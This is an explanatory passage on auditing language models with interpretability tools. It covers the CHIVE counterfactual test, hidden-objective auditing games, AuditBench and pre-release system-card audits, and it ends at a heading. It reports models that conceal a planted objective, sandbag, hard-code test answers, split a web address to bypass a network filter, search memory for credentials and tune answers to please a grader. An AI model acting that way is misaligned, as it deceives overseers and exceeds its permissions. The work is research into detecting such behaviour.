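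Any explanation that works may satisfy a developer who only wants to predict or steer a model, but that is often not enough for an auditor. Suppose a loan network has two internal parts that can each approve an application, one based on income and the other on postcode, and both agree on every application in the test data. A circuit with only the income part would reproduce every decision in that data. The lender could present this circuit as the explanation, even though the network would also approve people with low incomes in favoured postcodes.

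*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a network of this kind. An auditor can find out which explanation is right by intervening on one part at a time, but not by choosing the smallest circuit. For example, the auditor can take an application that both parts would refuse and force the postcode part to approve it. The network then approves the application, but the income-only circuit predicts a refusal. If no available experiment can tell the candidate explanations apart, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

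The test of whether a network follows an algorithm can also become too easy to pass. In causal abstraction, the formal version of this test, researchers propose an algorithm and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. The network passes if changing those values through the map changes its output as the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in which each value corresponds to fixed directions in the activations.

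*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has an activation that produces it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would answer, and substitute an activation that produces that answer. Researchers would then be attributing to the network a computation that the map performs.

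They tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm's one intermediate value recorded the order of the names. With complicated maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly, although those models couldn't do the task. With linear maps, it came close to a perfect fit to the largest model only at the end of training, so restricting the maps to linear ones helped distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

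The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a suitable map from limited data. On another task, one algorithm's score stayed around 50% even with complicated maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. Still, an auditor should ask what kinds of map the researchers allowed and whether maps of that kind also fit an untrained copy of the model.

Peer review doesn't reliably catch rival explanations. Lan and colleagues describe two conflicting studies of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining two things into a third, such as doing one shuffle of a pack of cards after another. Chughtai and colleagues published the first study in 2023 and Stander and colleagues the second in 2024, but Wu and colleagues didn't reconcile them until 2025. For about a year, a reader of only one paper would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

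### Predicting what the model does when the input changes

A good explanation should help people predict what the model would do with a different input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this standard to test interpretability tools on ordinary models, through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour and investigates it in four steps:

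1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An Opus agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It runs roughly 10 to 15 of these experiments per behaviour.
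4. A separate judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep those that average at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain code that picks a random whole number. With the parameters "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. The parameter names apparently caused the error, which occurred in only 1 of 30 answers after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

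The researchers use measured results as ground truth rather than the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turned these results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. For true claims, they chose edits that had changed it by 50 points or more, and for false claims, edits that had changed it by 15 or less. After they filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

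Another AI agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also send up to five queries to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each query to the NLA or the SAE covered up to 32 tokens, and the SAE listed the 15 strongest features for each token. The table shows the AUROC for three predictors.

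| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools worked better than just reading the conversation, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The researchers got the same result with a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with all 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering. Changing the number of queries or tokens made no real difference. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but it found no improvement. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles and three had worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

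### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the claim was about, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. The outputs almost never described how the two were connected. Only three of the 479 true claims examined had NLA descriptions with an explicit statement of cause. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

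Some descriptions did help. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

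In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour. The predictor had predicted that the change wouldn't matter, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had simply thought of one.

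Mistakes of this second kind are especially dangerous in an audit. When a tool changed the predictor's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit made no difference but fell from 73% to 63% where it did. An auditor who used such descriptions to decide whether a lender's model depends on postcode would be more likely to clear a model that does.

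### How far the result carries

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools might do better in a real audit. The behaviours in their test were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was hiding something, rather than what would have changed its behaviour. They may look only at unusually specific or surprising outputs, which could be more informative than the average output in the test.

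The tools had also done well in earlier tests on models with planted flaws, such as those in AuditBench. Training a model to have a narrow flaw tends to leave traces that look out of place. For example, if a model is hiding a secret word, the word may show up in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. By contrast, the causes in the CHIVE test were ordinary parts of the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues also excluded activation patching and steering, because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor must predict. Their result isn't evidence against those methods. They don't know the best achievable score, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

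Even so, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. Developers have used such tools in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. One system card stated that a model saw its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a claim about what would happen in different circumstances. The CHIVE tools didn't help with such claims. Most case studies in system cards also don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone, so it's hard to tell how much the tool added. The researchers would prefer to confirm causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations, though they admit that a clean experiment is often hard to design.

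People often defend these tools as a way to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. To examine this defence, Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs and described them, without the causes, to two Claude models that predated that work. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the defence for behaviour that someone has already noticed, because the models could often suggest the cause from a description alone. A tool could still be useful for scanning thousands of transcripts for behaviour that nobody has noticed.

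### Stated reasoning as a baseline

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it takes little effort, so it is a natural baseline for other explanations. When the researchers repeated the CHIVE test on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on, the predictor's AUROC from the transcript alone was 0.87, compared with 0.81 without reasoning. The reasoning may have helped, but the two tests used different claims, so the comparison isn't exact. The tools again did not improve the predictions, even on claims where the predictor was unsure.

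A tool adds little if it can't outperform the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may itself be wrong. Qwen had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, Qwen chose it in all 30 answers, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. After the agent moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30, so the show's position mattered far more than the reasoning suggested.

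In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which US President Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen described a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 answers, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When the agent gave the president a fictional name, Qwen described him as peace-seeking in only 3 of 30 answers. Qwen had apparently followed its knowledge of the real Wilson instead of the request.

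Explanations that models gave afterwards were no better. In tests without written reasoning, they didn't help other models predict the behaviour of the model being explained. The researchers then trained the models to give fuller explanations. These helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled strong predictors.

Models did better when trained to answer yes or no to whether an edit would change their behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But in a comparison of two small models, each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to its own workings, so an auditor shouldn't give a model's account of itself extra weight on that ground.

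### A checklist for auditors

A company under audit can make explanations misleading, so the auditor should produce them independently, using the version of the model that the company has in service. If the evidence comes from activation patching, the auditor can then follow a procedure from Lan and colleagues, slightly condensed here:

1. Define the behaviour and the hypothesis.
2. Collect the exact model version, code, prompts, random seeds and measures.
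3. Check that the prompts are relevant and that no test data has leaked.
4. Confirm that the corrupted prompts resemble normal ones and change the model's behaviour.
5. Check that the measure and the choice of parts to patch fit the claim.
6. Record the results for clean and corrupted prompts before patching.
7. Reproduce some of the patching results.
8. Repeat the tests with other measures, corruptions, seeds and types of prompt.
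9. Look for redundant parts and parts that work against the behaviour, and record the limits of the conclusion.

They illustrate this with an imaginary model that reads short descriptions of patients and marks possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers claim to have found the parts of the model responsible. The auditors approve the researchers' prompts and reproduce their main results, but notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of these parts have little effect or a negative one. The auditors therefore reject the claim, even though the results were reproducible.

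In their general guidelines, Lan and colleagues recommend a comparison with an untrained model, which these steps don't include. They also advise auditors to use random or complete sets of examples instead of favourable ones, and to retrain sparse autoencoders with different random seeds to see whether the same features appear. Auditors can first try a method on InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. They could also add the baseline from CHIVE by checking whether someone who read only the transcript would reach the same conclusion.

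Lan and colleagues also propose an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing studies after publication. It would collect replications, criticisms and negative results, which now tend to get lost in forum threads and private messages. Each claim would link to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If someone found a flaw in a measure, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that depended on it. Experts would also debate guidelines there and revise them as methods changed.

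The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues say they have yet to recruit the users it needs. They also warn that thorough checks may take too much computing power on the largest models, and that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They deliberately keep their guidelines general. For example, they tell auditors to repeat a test with other prompts and seeds, but not how many to use or how much the results may vary before the claim fails. Auditors have to decide both themselves, preferably before they see any results.

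## Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor checking an explanation starts from a known behaviour and a hypothesis about its cause, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective may have neither. Suppose a chatbot steers customers towards the bank's most expensive loans and denies it when asked. If nobody suspects this, the auditor doesn't know which questions to ask it, which inputs to change or which concepts to look for in its activations.

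Such a search is also hard to judge, because finding nothing could mean that the model has no hidden objective or that the auditor missed it. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. They keep the flaw secret from the auditors and count how often the auditors find it. They can repeat the exercise with different tools to measure each tool's uplift, which is how much better an auditor does with the tool than without it.

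### A model trained to please its grader

Much of this work uses a model organism from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues based it on an ordinary step in chatbot training, in which a second model, the reward model, scores the chatbot's answers in imitation of human judges. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot with information about those mistakes could get high scores for bad answers.

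The team invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. For instance, reward models supposedly favour recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette, and mark down advice to see a doctor. The team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper that listed all 52 biases, then trained it to act on 47 of them in its answers.

The team used the other five biases to test what the model had learned. The model acted on those as well, and on new biases that the team introduced only during testing. The behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had information that reward models rate them highly. Marks and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, which explained all its odd behaviours.

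At first the model readily admitted its objective. The team trained it to stop, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions, so the objective gave the model a reason to conceal it.

### How three of four teams found the objective

Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how the first team had trained it. After an open-ended search, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. A reader's notes on the paper, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, describe how the teams' access differed.

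| Team | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Weights, training data and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Yes |
| 4 | Queries only | No |

The teams tried many approaches, including cataloguing strange answers and asking the model to rate its own character. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The teams also tried prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When the start looked like private notes about something not to mention, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

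The decisive step for all three winning teams was finding the small part of the training data that discussed reward-model biases. They could then read the full list of biases or prompt the model for all the information it had about them.

The best-performing team needed only one researcher working for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, and the passages that activated it most strongly came from the planted documents.

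Marks and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the SAE's apparent success at extracting hidden information from the model. A semantic search tool, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found the incriminating documents just as well when given the same sentence. It didn't need the model's activations because the sentence and the documents are both about unwanted behaviour in AI systems.

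SAEs did better when the auditor started from an example of the model's odd behavior. A search for text resembling the chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some that represented reward-model biases. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features were one reason the model added chocolate.

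Access to the training data was probably decisive, but this can't be confirmed from the game because team 4 also lacked the weights. Team 3's success shows that SAEs weren't necessary. The data were also unusually helpful, since the researchers had put the whole answer in them. Marks and colleagues warn that a real fault may not come from any small set of documents, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

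Auditors did much worse in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors could test behaviour, examine internals and train the models further. According to a summary of the paper, they judged one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when they also wrongly accused two honest models. Both scores are below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

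### Handing the search to AI agents

A person can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start each run without that knowledge, so researchers can compare tools over many runs.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had an agent play the game of Marks and colleagues. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

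Boyer (2025) reports in reading-group notes on the paper that the combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If the runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of producing a correct report, ten reports would include at least one correct one about 75% of the time. The combining agent may therefore have received a correct report in many of the runs where it failed.

Results also depended on the tools. Bricken and colleagues describe interpretability tools and semantic search as key to winning. Boyer reports a highest win rate of 44% for any set-up, and says that an agent seemed to need at least one of those two kinds of tool. The agent did far worse when the interpretability tools covered data from all three stages of training, probably because the planted documents, which belonged to the first stage, were then harder to pick out. A real auditor wouldn't know which stage's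 data to use.

The team built two other agents for narrower tasks. One writes a test for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. These figures are more useful for planning an audit than the 13%, which comes from a game the researchers also used to develop the agent.

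### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the agents of Bricken and colleagues succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the planted documents but failed with one trained without them. An SAE might therefore be little more than a complicated way of searching the data. To test whether any tool could recover the objective from the model itself, they trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on generic text with no planted documents.

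The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate.

Without access to training data, agents with the NLA won 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's introduction to the method. Agents without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations throughout the answer. Some of these descriptions presented the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that linked them.

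This is a real improvement on a task that had previously depended on training data, though the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The conditions were also favourable, because the NLA was trained at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would have to guess the layer or train several NLAs.

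The NLA began as a copy of the model organism, so it had also learned about the fictitious Oxford paper. Its descriptions could therefore have mentioned reward-model biases even if the activation being described did not contain the idea. This would be a serious problem for an auditor who reported what the model was "thinking" as it wrote the recipe, though it matters little to one who only wants a lead.

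The NLA also helped agents that could search the data from all stages of training. It did not help agents that could search only the first stage, where a query such as "reward model" turned up the planted documents almost immediately. The agents limited to the first stage did better than those with all the data, which assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

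SAEs may still have some value here. Researchers at Anthropic rebuilt the model organism using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and found that simple black-box methods did not uncover its objective. An SAE for the ordinary Llama model had a feature related to reinforcement learning that was active when the rebuilt model exploited the biases. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

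### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one model organism may fail on another. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others need a particular context. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

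They planted each behaviour in two ways. The "transcript" models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The "document" models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way.

Many of these models confessed too easily to be good stand-ins for a model that hides its aims. In a blog post on the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document models on about 51%. They therefore trained the models to conceal their behaviour. The milder training gave a model evasive answers to imitate. The stricter training also penalised the original confessions and reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%.

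Overt flaws are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of two harmless models.

The auditor in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 set-ups, which makes 896 runs per set-up. The basic set-up allowed only chat, including control of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The other 12 each added one tool:

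- Four were black-box tools. One was prefilling. Another had the model write the user's next message, and a third had it continue plain text outside the chat format. The fourth gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in long conversations.
- Five were white-box tools: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict.
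- Three were "scaffolded" versions of the first three black-box tools. A second model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

At the end of each run, the agent submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
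| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These rates would be lower under a stricter rule, because a report that listed ten faults would count as a success even if nine were imaginary. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten.

The best tool's success rate also varied widely between models. Scaffolded text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document models with the milder concealment and 82.6% on those with the stricter kind. Since the four groups are equal in size, its average on transcript models must have been only about 31%. The document models learned their behaviour from plain text, so continuing plain text may lead them to reproduce their training text. If so, the tool recovers training data through the model, much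 as the winning human teams recovered it from the files.

White-box tools helped in only one of the four groups. The table gives the average for all five.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Transcripts | Milder | About 34% in both cases |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 percentage points lower |
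| Transcripts | Stricter | 3.8 percentage points lower |

On transcript models with the stricter concealment, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

Results for some individual models differed sharply from the averages. One document model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. With SAEs it succeeded in eight, because features for AI governance and criticism of government systems gave it a subject to ask about. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. However, the researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their tools, so these results may overstate how well all of the tools work.

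No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the scaffolded tool had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found this favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

### When the agent has the evidence and misses it

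Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. They found that some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

Agents often didn't use a tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it. When prefilling, agents often wrote an opening the model would probably have produced anyway, which wasted the chance to push the model into saying something unusual.

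A tool can also draw an agent away from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri helped agents identify a habit of deferring to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone). But they identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead.

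An agent may look at the right evidence and not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

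The last of these causes also occurs in human work. Confirming that a chatbot recommends expensive loans is much easier than thinking of that possibility after reading a list of 50 active features, several of which concern money.

### How closely planted flaws resemble natural ones

All these results depend on how well a planted flaw represents one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training leaves readable traces in the activations, while an accidental one might be more spread out.

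Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a good model organism should show its flaw only when the trigger is present, keep the original model's abilities, and otherwise write and compute much as that model does. Most earlier studies reported little beyond how often the flaw appeared. Wang and colleagues include AuditBench among these studies, though its current version also checks whether the models still follow instructions.

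The study examined 80 small models from a published collection called Pando, each with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car. The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means a judge can't tell it from the original's. One model had learned to answer with a single word and gave no reasons even when asked, so auditors lacked the evidence that is easiest to collect.

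Wang and colleagues retrained these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers instead of imitating a single correct one. This repaired much of the damage. The logit lens also revealed the hidden rules better after retraining, mostly in the models that recovered most. In a second collection, of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. An auditor who tried the logit lens only on damaged models could wrongly dismiss it.

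The team then built more realistic examples by giving a language model one of three biases in answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommending more aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They trained only on the final answers, so any reasoning the models wrote came from the original model. An agent then audited 163 versions.

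It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. White-box tools helped with race, but steering made the audits of age bias less successful. Without white-box tools, the best predictor of success was how often a model mentioned the patient's trait in its reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring models showed that an auditor can't count on such disclosure.

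Flaws were sometimes easier and sometimes harder to find in models that stayed closer to the original. Among models with the racial bias, reasoning and activations both revealed more about the bias when the model kept more of its medical accuracy. Among models with the gender bias, activations revealed less when the model kept more of its conversational ability. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that their measures only approximate realism. The results show that the training recipe can change how useful a tool appears, but auditors can't use them to correct AuditBench's figures.

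### Weak tools or unskilled auditors

The main problem with the black-box tools in AuditBench was how the auditor used them. Scaffolding keeps the same technique, but the agent no longer has to think up prompts. This change alone raised the success rate for plain-text continuation from about 35% to 58%.

There is no comparable result for white-box tools. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit in any of the four groups, even after the researchers filtered out much of the noise. In the CHIVE test, models much stronger than Haiku 4.5 also gained nothing from tools that read activations, which suggests the tools themselves are part of the problem.

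However, AuditBench gave its black-box tools an advantage. The white-box tools (SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles) read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded black-box tools generated new prompts and could take hints from the agent. If a model changes its behaviour only for users from Anthropic, its activations on generic prompts may show no sign of this. Running the white-box tools on the prompts that the scaffolded tools generated would be a fairer comparison.

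Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap between what tools reveal and what auditors find. Such agents would also write better prompts on their own, so white-box tools could help less even as audits improve.

For now, an auditor of the bank's chatbot should start with a large and varied set of prompts, including some outside the chat format, and should ask to search the training data. The auditor should also try the same procedure on model organisms that steer customers towards expensive loans. Several training recipes should be used to make them, since nobody knows which recipe produces a flaw most like one the bank introduced by accident.

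## Pre-release audits and the problem of showing absence

In an auditing game, somebody knows the flaw, but a developer about to release a new model has no such answer to check against, and there may be no flaw to find. In 2026 Anthropic used many of the same tools on its own models before release and described the results in its system cards. The system cards show what internal evidence has contributed to real audits, and that it is still far from establishing that a model has no hidden objective.

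### Faults that developers found from the inside

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages for no apparent reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its activations to trace the switches to faulty training data. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, because developers can inspect the data without trusting the tool. However, the tool only helped to explain a fault that was already visible.

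Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a wider search. The team picked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for concepts such as deception and distress, and sampled transcripts at intervals during training. They flagged any transcript in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about deception. People read the most worrying groups.

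In one flagged transcript, the task required deleting some files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when it did this. The solution was valid and would probably have passed a check of the result alone. Anthropic worried that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

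Some of the most striking cases could have been caught without interpretability tools. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer with a confidence interval that it described in its written reasoning as "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active, but a careful reader of the transcript would also have caught the deception.

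An active feature also doesn't show what caused the behaviour. In another session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening the feature reduced the search because the model did the task by ordinary means instead, but strengthening it also reduced the search, often because the model refused to continue. An auditor who saw only that the feature was active could not tell whether it was making the search more or less likely.

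By June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported running probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. An AI investigator then examined the worrying transcripts with an NLA. In one, a rule forbade direct internet access. The model wrote that it was checking whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into fragments to get past a filter. The NLA described this as a trick to bypass the filter, although anyone who could read code could also have seen this from the command.

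In a second case, which is more informative but harder to confirm, the model abandoned a supposedly exhaustive search after one query. The NLA descriptions mentioned an exhausted token budget, although the model's text did not and 2.43 million tokens remained. Anthropic warns that an NLA description shows at most that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is acting on that concept.

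### Writing for the grader

The most thorough of these investigations combined several methods. If a model recognises during training that another model is grading its answers, it may learn to please the grader instead of doing the job well. Anthropic took coding transcripts from the training of a version of Mythos 5, ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each, and had Claude judge whether the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader.

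References to a grader were common in the kinds of task the company had already classed as easy to exploit, and they became more common as training went on. Most of the descriptions noted only that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was choosing its actions to satisfy one. The model almost never mentioned this in its text. Linear probes built from pairs of prompts, only one of which mentioned grading, pointed to the same tasks and transcripts.

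The team then steered the model's activations away from grader awareness to test whether this changed its behaviour. The model flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, praised its own conduct less and announced less often that it was following instructions. Its rewards on these tasks also fell. This is much better evidence than the descriptions alone, because the intervention changed the behaviour.

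The effects were mostly superficial, and grader awareness was low in transcripts from real use inside the company. Anthropic concluded that the finding did not raise concerns about the model's alignment, but that grader awareness could make behaviour in training a poor guide to behaviour in use. The version studied differed from the final Mythos 5 in ways that could matter, so the result may not hold for the released model.

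### What decided the releases

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, rather than because of internal evidence. It gave access only to partners working on cyber defence. For the first time, Anthropic also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its own staff use a model widely. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

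Anthropic later raised that rating. In August 2026 it published a 186-page risk report, which, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, up from very low in February. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, rather than to anything researchers had seen in the models' activations.

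In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from the November models was still low, but described Anthropic's risk judgements in general as "a function of vibes". Evidence from model internals has helped Anthropic fix problems in training and decide how much to trust its own tests, but the reasons it has published for withholding a model or changing a risk rating have been based on capabilities and behaviour.

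### Models that recognise a test

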